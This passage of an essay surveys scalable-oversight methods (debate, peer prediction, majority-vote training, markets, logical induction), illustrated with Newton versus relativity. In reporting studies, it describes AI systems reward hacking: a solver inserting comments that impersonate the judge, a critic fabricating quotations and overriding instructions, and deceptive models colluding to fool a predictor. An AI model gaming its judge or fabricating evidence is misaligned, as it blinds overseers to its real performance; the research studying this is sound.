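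4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until a human can judge what is left.

The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

Suppose an argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, and both systems can detect that exactly one is false but cannot identify which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but rejects the conclusion, because one subclaim must be false. The prover can challenge the 90% for any subclaim as too low. It gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing.

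Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match any dishonest prover on average without much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover is sure to win only if it can correctly answer every subquestion its argument raises and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing.

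Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, which gives ρ = 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, an error rate of one in ten per step can be enough to break the chain every time, so ρ = 10. A lower ρ is better, because the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With three levels, the reward is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10.

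The rules therefore favour conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, such as Newton's laws, which are supported by thousands of observed orbits and falling bodies. By contrast, the calculation that those laws miss 43 arcseconds of Mercury's advance is a chain of steps, and one wrong step invalidates it. An honest prover who knew only unstable arguments for a true conclusion could lose, because the estimator cannot distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones.

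The proof also relies on correct human judgments at the last step. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

### Training a solver against a critic

Whether debate improves training is a separate question from whether honest play can win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the first on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge sets the reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

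A language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned two roles at once, a solver that wrote solutions and a critic that attacked them. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve only about 66% of the problems. It voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that based the reward on them.

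| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading the critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability matters more than the 45% gain because an overseer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so would not know when to stop training.

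The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic used bold type and quibbled about the wording of problems. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode this instruction because objecting earned more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solver's work. Giving the solver a rebuttal then raised its accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the normal judge.

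In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, since only the solver's first answer matters after training. This is reasonable when every answer is either right or wrong. A critic that attacks everything would be a greater problem for an approximately true theory like Newton's, because the critic could always point to a real error. The experiment gave no credit for nearly right answers, and Kenton and colleagues leave open whether the benefit carries over to tasks without checkable answers.

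### Learning from verdicts alone

An AI system in training also has to discover which arguments will convince the judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier theory mostly ignored this. In their model, the debaters see only the judge's verdicts, never the right answers. A debater may lose because its answer was wrong or because it argued poorly, and it may win only because its opponent missed a chance to beat it.

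In one of their examples, a question has two possible answers and the proposer can use one of two arguments. The good argument leads the judge to the right verdict whatever the opponent replies, but with the bad one the verdict depends on the reply. If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, and the opponent concedes, the proposer wins and has no reason to change. One start in four is like this, so on average the proposer is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds, however long training lasts.

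The opponent may concede because the usual scoring counts every loss, and in the worst case it loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only losses that the opponent could have avoided. The opponent then does best by always objecting, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Even with this scoring, opponents in another example give wrong answers half the time in the worst case, while two systems that cooperate to get as much information as possible from the judge make at most one mistake.

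A few mistakes by the judge can cause many more by the system. When a system learns from labelled examples and 1% of the labels are wrong, its error rate can approach 1%. For debate, Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which the number of wrong answers grows with the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by d, the number of mistakes the system would make while learning from a perfect judge. If d is 10, wrong verdicts in 1% of debates could keep the system's error rate around 10%. Judges would probably make more mistakes about approximate theories than about primes, because the right verdict is less clear.

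### How reliable are the judges?

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with solutions in which experts had marked the errors. Models from 2024 and 2025 had to decide whether a solution was flawed and then identify the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the flaw.

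The hardest test used arguments about whether a computer program works. Recchia and colleagues kept only arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some cases may have no single right diagnosis.

When a judge's verdicts are used to train a system that proposes theories, the reason for a verdict matters as much as the verdict itself. A judge might reject Newton's account of the planets because the critic made up an error in its prediction of Venus's orbit. The system then gets the same reward as if the critic had cited the real error in the prediction of Mercury's orbit, but if it tries to fix the made-up error, it will work on the wrong problem.

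People who know that an AI system is usually right may also defer to it too much. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 participants difficult questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and let them question GPT-3.5. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the model's answers, which were right 75% of the time.

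Half the participants first read arguments by the model for both possible answers, which is a simple form of debate. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly better than the other half's 69%. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, although this analysis was exploratory. Their stated probabilities were slightly worse by the Brier score. In a second study, participants checked an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

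### Putting Newton's laws to the debaters

The physics team avoided questions without one clearly right answer, which are the kind that a useful but false theory raises. The analysis below applies the published rules to Newton's laws and does not report an experimental result.

If the question is "Is Newtonian mechanics true?", a debater who answers yes will lose to an honest opponent who cites Mercury's orbit. The disagreement soon narrows to whether Mercury's perihelion advances 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicts, which the judge can look up. The debate has worked as intended, but the theory gets no reward for being approximately true.

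Barnes and Christiano changed the rules so that debaters argue about which answer is better rather than whether a claim is true. This helps if debaters can choose their own answers. When the question is whether a theory is true, "No, but its errors for the planets are below 1 part in 10 million" gives the judge more information than "no", so a debater has a reason to state the theory's accuracy and domain.

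The overseer can also ask whether a theory is accurate to within a given error in a given domain. An opponent then has to name a case in the domain where the theory's error is larger. The table shows who should win when the question is about the advance of Mercury's perihelion over a century and the overseer sets the allowed error as a share of the total angle Mercury travels.

| Allowed error | In arcseconds | An ellipse that never turns | Newton | Einstein |
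|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 100,000 | 5,380 | wins | wins | wins |
| 1 part in a million | 538 | loses | wins | wins |
| 1 part in 10 million | 54 | loses | wins | wins |
| 1 part in 100 million | 5.4 | loses | loses | wins |

If the overseer rewards a theory for each debate it wins, Newton's laws get three quarters of the reward and Einstein's get all of it. This arithmetic settles whether Mercury's orbit counts against Newton, but not which errors and domains belong on the list. A debater who could choose them would allow an error of 1 part in 100,000 and always win. In the physics debates, a separate person, the question-definer, explained what a question meant without seeing the debate. Such a person could fix the list in advance, but would have to know what the users need. An ellipse that turns by the measured amount would also win all four debates, so the overseer would need a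 further question about what each theory explains without being fitted to the measurements.

Some of these debates will take place before anyone has made the measurement. The debaters can then state probabilities, but the rule for winning has to change because it rewards overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who reports 99.99% will, in 98 cases out of 100, beat one who reports 98%. Barnes and Christiano replace the win with a proper scoring rule. Under the log score, the overconfident debater scores about 0.09 lower per claim on average.

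Debate helps less when nobody can make the measurement. In 1850 no opponent could have produced a counterexample to the claim "accurate to within 1% at any speed". Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. An opponent could then have pointed out that astronomers had measured only slow bodies, exposing an overstatement that the log score could not penalize. But the same objection applies to correct predictions about new cases, and Irving and colleagues concede that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything. The dispute over Vulcan in 1870 was like the hidden coin, since neither side could show the judge the planet or prove that it wasn't there.

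The other rewording asks whether a theory is closer to the truth than its rival. Newton's theory should easily beat Aristotle's and lose to Einstein's, which is at least as accurate as Newton's wherever anyone has compared the two. The losing side in either debate couldn't win by choosing different measurements, so the judge doesn't need an exact definition of closeness.

Ptolemy and Copernicus are harder to compare. Copernicus's defender could cite the longitudes of the outer planets in Tycho's notebooks, and Ptolemy's defender could cite the latitudes. Both would be right, so the judge would have to decide how much weight to give each quantity. The debaters would then be arguing about how to measure distance from the truth, and the answer can depend on the language they use, as with the weather reports. In 1610 there was almost no basis for choosing between Copernicus and Tycho, but a debate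 must have a loser unless the judge can declare a tie. A scheme that rewards models for agreeing doesn't have this problem.

Comparisons may also be easier to exploit. Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, using a judge that compared two solutions side by side. Things other than correctness influenced the judge's choices, and reward hacking set in faster than when the judge evaluated one solution at a time. Asking the judge which theory is closer to the truth also makes the reward for Newton's laws depend on the rival theory, as Vassend's interpretation of probability does, whereas the list of allowed errors gives them a reward of three quarters regardless of the rival.

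## Peer prediction: scoring models against one another's answers

Even a debate requires someone to decide who won. An overseer who can't tell who won can instead ask several models the same question and compare their answers.

Suppose an overseer asks three models how far the clocks on navigation satellites drift from clocks on the ground. Two models use Newtonian physics, in which time runs at the same rate everywhere, and answer zero. The third uses relativity and correctly answers that the satellite clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day, because weaker gravity speeds them up by nearly 46 microseconds and their orbital speed slows them by a little over 7. The difference matters because receivers work out their position from the travel time of radio signals, which cover more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds. But if the overseer gives a point to every model that agrees with the majority,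 only the two Newtonian models score.

Peer prediction is a family of scoring schemes that grew out of research on crowdsourcing. These schemes reward a report for helping to predict other reports, whether or not it matches them.

### Rewarding a report for the help it gives

Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen adapted peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Their scheme works as follows:

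1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. The overseer picks one participant as the source and another as the target.
3. A separate model, here called the predictor, estimates how likely the target's exact answer is without seeing the source's answer.
4. The predictor reads the source's answer and estimates again.
5. The source earns the improvement, and the overseer repeats the process for every pair of participants and every predictor.

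In symbols,

reward to the source = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The predictor can be rewarded with the log score of its forecasts to keep them honest. In the experiments, it was also given three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it could learn how they tend to answer. The answers included written reasoning and were typically 300 to 1,000 words long.

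The paper's first theorem assumes that every participant has a private answer, which it believes, and that participants and predictors share the same expectations about how those answers are related. If everyone else is honest, no participant can then expect to gain by misreporting, because altering an answer can't add information about the other answers and may lose some. Participants could agree to give a meaningless reply every time, but then no reply would help the predictor and they would all score zero. The theorem shows that no stable agreement among participants gives them a higher average score than honesty.

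This is a guarantee of honesty, not of truth. Two Newtonian models that sincerely answer zero meet its conditions perfectly.

Real models have learned different things, so they won't share expectations. A second theorem allows for these differences if the groups of participants and predictors are large and representative enough. The required size depends on how much one answer can reveal about another and how far the models' expectations differ. If both quantities are bounded by 1 on the log scale, questions have four possible answers, and the overseer wants misreporting to gain less than 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 predictors. The main training experiment used four participants and one predictor, so it tests how the method works in practice more than it tests the guarantee.

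### The satellite clocks again

Suppose the predictor at first gives any model a 0.6 chance of answering zero and a 0.4 chance of answering 38. After reading one model's zero, it raises the chance that another model answers zero to 0.8. After reading a 38, it lowers that chance to 0.3. The table shows what each model earns if it submits only a number.

| Source | For predicting a Newtonian model | For predicting the relativistic model | Average |
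|---|---|---|---|
| Newtonian model | 0.29 | −0.69 | −0.20 |
| Relativistic model | −0.69 | | −0.69 |

The relativistic model still comes last, but it could do better by explaining its answer. If it writes that Newtonian physics gives zero and relativity corrects this to 38, the predictor might raise its probability of a zero from the others to 0.9, and the relativistic model would earn 0.41 for each of the others. The researchers use this idea to argue that a well-informed source can teach the predictor to imitate a less informed target, while a less informed source can't do the reverse.

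But the relativistic model can earn more easily if it has learned that the other two are Newtonian. It can then answer zero and collect a higher total, 0.29 for each of them. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, because the model now has information about its peers that the predictor lacks. If the predictor had it too, it would expect zero from them whatever it read, and the true answer would earn nothing. The slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* acknowledge that a model has no incentive to report information when it can tell that nobody else has it. As a heuristic, they suggest making the group so large and diverse that no model can be sure it is the only one with the information. This may be hard to achieve for a new scientific theory, which usually starts with one person who has good reason to think nobody else has thought of it.

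### Small predictors and large participants

To test the scheme as a training reward, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it, without an answer key, to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. This recovered most of the accuracy lost in the fine-tuning, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters to Llama's 8 billion. Having a 7-billion-parameter model mark the answers directly worked less well.

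When the researchers scored answers without training on them, a weak predictor was often better than a stronger one at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Models that graded answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive participants 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. The researchers compare the predictor to a juror. A juror who can't work out the case alone relies more on witnesses, so an honest witness helps more and a lying one does more damage.

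Peer prediction detects deception more easily than error. Average scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 across physics topics and 0.80 across mathematics topics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so topics with higher scores tended to have lower accuracy. For single answers, the highest correlation was about 0.19, with a predictor of half a billion parameters. With a predictor of 7 billion parameters it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score slightly higher. The researchers recommend choosing a predictor by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so an overseer needs some ground truth to set up the scheme.

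The participants can also mislead the predictor together. With a predictor of 7 billion parameters, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. A much smaller predictor was harder to mislead, but gave mixed results when three of the four participants were deceptive. The theorems cover deception by a single model, not collusion among several.

### Can Alice predict Bob?

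The slides begin with a simpler test, which needs no predictor. Alice and Bob each answer a question and guess the other's answer. Alice ranks above Bob if she guesses his answer correctly and he fails to guess hers.

The example in the slides is a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3. It makes four turns, not the obvious three, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn. The problem appeared in the SAT, an American university entrance test, in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is four can often see why others will answer three, but people who answer three tend to expect everyone to agree.

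The test gives the right result for the satellite clocks, and the overseer doesn't have to know any physics. The relativistic model can reproduce the Newtonian calculation, so it correctly predicts that the others will answer zero. Each Newtonian model predicts that every model will answer zero, which is right about the other Newtonian model but wrong about the relativistic one. The two Newtonian models therefore tie, and the relativistic model ranks first even though it loses the vote.

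This works only while the Newtonian models don't know what relativity predicts. A model that had read about relativity but rejected it could guess the relativistic answer, 38, while still answering zero itself, and the test would end in a tie. Language models learn from much the same books and websites, so an overseer should expect ties over any well-known theory.

A model that only imitates others can also pass. Suppose it has no theory of clocks but has learned from old transcripts that Newtonian models answer zero. It guesses zero for them and gives a random number, such as 17 microseconds, as its own answer. They can't guess 17, so the imitator ranks above them. If it has also memorized the relativistic model's answer, it ranks above that model too. The slides describe this strategy of guessing honestly and answering at random, which is one reason for adding the predictor. A random answer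 doesn't help the predictor, so it earns nothing on average.

A different kind of imitator can score well with the predictor, because a model that repeats the usual answer helps the predictor as much as one that worked the answer out. New questions offer some protection. For example, a model that uses relativity can calculate the drift of a clock in an unfamiliar orbit, but a model that has only memorized past answers can't.

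### Training a model on its own majority vote

A single model's repeated answers can also serve as peers for one another. In the most common method, the model answers each question many times, and every attempt that matches the most frequent answer gets a reward of 1. Since 2025 this has become a popular way to train on problems without an answer key. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), points out that this consensus comes from the model itself and doesn't independently guarantee correctness.

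In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that under simple assumptions this reward drives a model towards whichever answer it favoured at the start. If each round of training ran to completion, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. With a factor of 2.7, a model that answers zero to the clock question in two thirds of its attempts would do so 84% of the time after one completed round and 94% after two.

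The team trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At first it did as well as a copy trained on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The most stable settings the team could find only delayed this collapse to around 1,000 training steps. Rewards for confidence instead of agreement failed differently, with some producing very short answers and others endless repetition. Training on small sets of problems avoided collapse.

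If the vote only reinforces the answers a model already tends to give, the early gains are puzzling. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain them in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at many problems together. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of problems and applies the total to the whole model. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so a wrong label does little harm unless many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

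They tested this by corrupting correct labels, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table shows how closely each resulting adjustment matched the one from correct labels, where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated direction and −1 the opposite direction.

| Share of wrong labels | Errors at random | Errors that follow the rule |
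|---|---|---|
| About 10% | about 1 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | about 1 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | about 1 | −0.13 |

Majority votes on the same answers were wrong 7.5% of the time and scored about 1, because their errors had little in common. Training on votes also corrected mistakes on new problems. After 20 training steps, a model got 13 right out of 66 hard problems that its majority answer had first got wrong, about three times as many as chance would explain. Training on correct labels worked better, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on a set of 500 problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes.

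These runs were far shorter than the 1,000 steps that ended in collapse, but Wilson and colleagues already found that errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. One explanation for what happens later, from *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), is that a change that shifts all of a model's answers the same way earns reward on every problem, while a change specific to one problem earns only that problem's share. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to everything. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that masking the wrong majority labels also stabilized training, but an overseer can only do that if they know which labels are wrong.

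Training on votes can average out scattered mistakes, such as slips in arithmetic, but a false theory produces shared ones. A Newtonian model's errors about satellite clocks, Mercury and the bending of starlight all come from the same theory. They resemble errors that follow a rule, so I expect training on votes to strengthen them.

### When a second model is surprised

Disagreement between models can warn that an answer may be wrong. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question, then gave the answer to a second model. They measured how improbable the answer's words were under the second model (its surprise) and how spread out its predictions of the next word were (its uncertainty). The second model didn't have to solve the problem or state whether the answer was correct.

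The table compares the better of these two signals with the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Second model's reaction | First model's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 0.73 | 0.60 |
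| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Trivia, with a passage to consult | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Trivia, without a passage | 0.75 | 0.78 |

A second model helped most on multiple-choice questions, where the first model was often confidently wrong. The second model didn't have to be more capable there, and some of the best results came from two models of similar size from different developers, presumably because they had learned different mistakes. On trivia, a stronger second model helped, since a weaker one often lacked the same facts as the first. For school mathematics, having the second model solve the problem and comparing the two answers worked much better, with a figure of 0.90, but took more computation.

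The warning disappears when both models make the same mistake. In one pairing of similarly accurate models on trivia, the second model's surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing. A Newtonian model would also not be surprised by another Newtonian model's claim that satellite clocks don't drift. A relativistic model would be surprised by that claim, but the Newtonian model would be just as surprised by the relativistic model's answer of 38 microseconds. The overseer can infer from disagreement that at least one model is wrong and that the question deserves a closer look, but not which model to reward.

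### Experts who can only say no

Human specialists may be able to reject a wrong answer in their field even when they can't name the right one. A heart specialist might be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such rejections to estimate how often an AI system is right.

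Each question has K possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and one specialist for each answer. The overseer picks a specialist at random and asks whether their answer is the right one. A "yes" supplies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer. An AI system that is right never picks the ruled-out answer, while one that is wrong picks it once in every K − 1 cases. If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer, then

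estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A ruled-out answer gives less information than a correct one, so at that accuracy the overseer needs nearly four times as many ruled-out answers as correct ones for an equally precise estimate.

The researchers tried the formula on standard benchmarks, with 300 ruled-out answers per run (120 for the science questions).

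| Benchmark | Average estimate from ruled-out answers | Spread across three runs | Accuracy by the full answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge | 77.0% | 12.5 points | 78.0% |
| Medicine | 92.7% | 1.5 points | 92.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 59.2% | 3.8 points | 59.5% |
| Mathematics | 48.4% | 10.8 points | 44.2% |

The averages are close, but a single run could be far off. Combining more ruled-out answers with some correct ones reduced the spread on broad knowledge to 1.6 points. Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out answers to guide programs that automatically design systems of cooperating language models, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. In all these tests they generated the rejections from answer keys, so how reliably real specialists would reject wrong answers remains open.

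The method can't rank theories directly if all of them are false. Suppose the question is which of four options is strictly true: Aristotle's, Ptolemy's, Newton's or Einstein's theory. If none is, every specialist should say no. Each theory then differs from the ruled-out option three times in four, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 3 × 0.75 − 2, or 25%.

Peer prediction works better if the overseer asks about measurements and offers ranges as answers. For the satellite clocks, the options could be that each day they lose more than 1 microsecond against ground clocks, stay within 1, gain between 1 and 100, or gain more than 100. Exactly one option is true. An engineer who has watched uncorrected receivers drift off course could rule out "stay within 1" without knowing any relativity. Over many such questions, a false theory earns credit for each range it gets right, so Newton's physics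 would rank well above Aristotle's.

Separating Newton from Einstein takes more data. If Newton's laws gave the right range for 95% of the questions and Einstein's for all of them, an estimate of Newton's accuracy from 100 ruled-out answers would have a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, almost as large as the gap. With 1,000 it would be 1.2 points. The ranges and the mix of questions again have to come from the overseer. The specialists also must not share the theory's mistake, as they would have in 1850, when any physicist would have confidently ruled out the range that contains 38.

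### Newtonian mechanics before and after a rival

The table shows the scores a Newtonian model would get for answering zero to the clock question, depending on which other models the overseer asks. The peer prediction scores use the same probabilities as before and assume the models submit only numbers.

| Models questioned | Majority vote | Peer prediction | Alice and Bob's test |
|---|---|---|---|
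| Three Newtonian | 1 | 0.29 | ties with both |
| Two Newtonian, one relativistic | 1 | −0.20 | ties with one, loses to the other |
| One Newtonian, two relativistic | 0 | −0.69 | loses to both |

Until a rival theory exists, Newtonian mechanics gets top marks even when its answer is wrong, and the overseer sees no disagreement that would alert them to a problem. One relativistic model is enough to change the result of Alice and Bob's test, but the vote changes only when relativistic models are in the majority. Newton's laws keep their full reward for a stone dropped from a tower, whichever other models take part, because the two theories agree there.

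None of these scores would protect the first relativistic model for long. If the overseer trained it on majority votes alongside two Newtonian models, it would learn to give their answer of zero. A market, which combines opinions into a price, could at least reward the relativistic model once someone put a clock into orbit to test its prediction.

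## Markets and logical induction: paying theories for correct bets

An overseer could run a prediction market by selling shares that pay $1 each if satellite clocks turn out to gain between 1 and 100 microseconds a day, and nothing otherwise. The relativistic model, outvoted two to one by the Newtonian models, could buy these shares cheaply and collect once someone put a clock into orbit. If a share costs 65 cents, traders expect to gain by buying if they think the event has more than a 65% chance, and by selling if they think it has less. People therefore often read the price as the market's credence.

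### Two traders and one event

Suppose traders A and B each hold half of the money in a market, or 0.5. A gives an event a credence of 0.8 and B gives it 0.5. Both follow the Kelly rule, which sets the size of a bet so as to maximize the expected logarithm of the trader's wealth. Purchases and sales then balance at the average of the two credences, weighted by wealth:

price = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

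At that price, A buys about 0.33 shares from B for 0.214. If the event happens, the shares pay 0.33 and A has gained 0.115 at B's expense. For any trader who follows the rule,

new wealth = old wealth × (credence in what happened ÷ price of what happened)

| Outcome | Wealth of A | Wealth of B |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.615 | 0.385 |
| The event does not happen | 0.286 | 0.714 |

Bayes' theorem gives the same numbers if A and B are hypotheses with a prior probability of 0.5 each, so wealth here corresponds to probability. The logarithm of a trader's wealth rises by its own log score minus the log score of the price, so a trader that agrees with the price gets no richer. Suppose the three clock models start with equal wealth, and the two Newtonian models each give the true range a credence of 0.02 while the relativistic model gives it 0.98. The price is then 0.34, and when the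 clock goes up, the relativistic model ends with 96% of the money.

A market containing only the two wrong coin models would be as overconfident as Bayesian comparison. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, a share in heads would cost about 60 cents. But a market can also admit a trader with no theory of the coin. If the trader noticed that these shares paid out only half the time, it could sell them at a profit until the price fell.

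### A trader that knows one subject

A hypothesis in a Bayesian comparison has to assign a probability to all the data. Conservation of energy can't do this because, for example, it doesn't determine the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In a market, a trader can bet based on conservation of energy without betting on tritium's half-life.

Suppose A and B now hold 0.4 each, and a third trader holds 0.2 and bets only on questions about energy. The first question is whether tritium's half-life is longer than 12 years. A says 0.8 and B says 0.5, so the price is again 0.65, and the answer is yes (it is about 12.3 years). The second question is whether an inventor's wheel will turn for a month without a source of power. A says 0.1, B says 0.3 and the energy trader says 0.01, so the price is 0.144. The wheel stops before the month is over, so the answer is no.

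| Stage | A | B | Energy trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After the tritium question | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| After the wheel stops | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The energy trader loses nothing on tritium and gains on the wheel. An overseer who lets a system declare its own domain has to decide how much to reward it for not answering. Nobody has to set that reward in a market, because abstaining always has the same result as agreeing with the price.

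### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market of this kind to describe good reasoning about mathematics. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as confident in a claim's consequences as in the claim itself. The 87,653rd digit of π follows from basic arithmetic, so an ideal Bayesian who is certain of basic arithmetic must be certain of that digit without calculating it. Real reasoners need time to work out such consequences, and they need sensible credences in the meantime.

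In the logical induction market, every sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a public list of proved sentences. The traders are computer programs that read the price history each day and issue orders to buy and sell. A trader's running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

The size of each order also has to vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise a sentence such as "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" would have no stable price. Below 50 cents it is true, so traders would buy it, and at 50 cents or more it is false, so they would sell it. If their orders change continuously, there is a price between buying and selling at which they do neither.

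Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the sentences proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed loss but can rise without limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the prover publishes that sentence on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk, and it gains 50 cents every day after that. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader within the time limit can exploit it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, notes that the exact time limit is not crucial.

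Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce prices that meet the criterion, whatever the theorem prover:

1. List all the trading programs, cap the losses of each, and merge them into one combined trader, giving less weight to programs further down the list.
2. On day n, search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the open questions turn out. Continuity guarantees that such prices exist.
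3. Over all days, the combined trader then gains less than $1. If any single program could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none can.

The criterion implies that every price settles down, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, some trader would keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. If a program can quickly list theorems that take the prover a long time to prove, the market eventually prices them near $1 long before the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. If nobody has a fast way to predict distant digits of π, the market eventually gives each possible digit a 10% chance.

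These guarantees are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can work out how many days the price of each theorem will take to come within, say, a cent of $1, and they call their algorithm impractical. They also point out that a market could price claims about things other than mathematics, such as the next image from a webcam. It could presumably price claims about planets too, but it could meet the criterion and still be badly wrong about Mercury's orbit for centuries.

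### Wealth as a degree of truth

When Ngo argued for degrees of truth in 2024, he criticized logical induction in passing for assigning credences to propositions. In *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology* (2026), he withdrew that criticism. The market's prices are credences, but each trader also has wealth. Ngo compares a trader to a model of the world, and its wealth to that model's degree of truth. Traders resemble scientific theories in ways that Bayesian hypotheses do not. At any given time, most traders are not yet under consideration. They can also specialize in surprising predictions, and many can succeed at once in different fields.

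Ngo names four gaps between this market and a formal account of science:

- Traders earn nothing from old evidence. In 1915, shares in Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds would already have cost nearly $1, so Einstein's theory would have gained nothing by buying them. Giving it credit afterwards seems to require rerunning the whole market, because its bets would have changed the prices.
- Traders need not contain a model of anything. If "A or B" is cheaper than A alone, a program can buy the first and sell the second at a sure profit without any view about A or B.
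- A patched theory should inherit most of the credit its predecessor earned, but each trader starts afresh. Ngo suggests letting traders give money to one another or invest in one another.
- Wealth is rivalrous, meaning that one trader's share leaves less for the rest. Truth isn't.

Garrabrant and colleagues had already conceded much of the first point. They claim only a weak solution to the problem of old evidence, because their market finds its "theories" by running through every possible program.

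### A hundred versions of Newton

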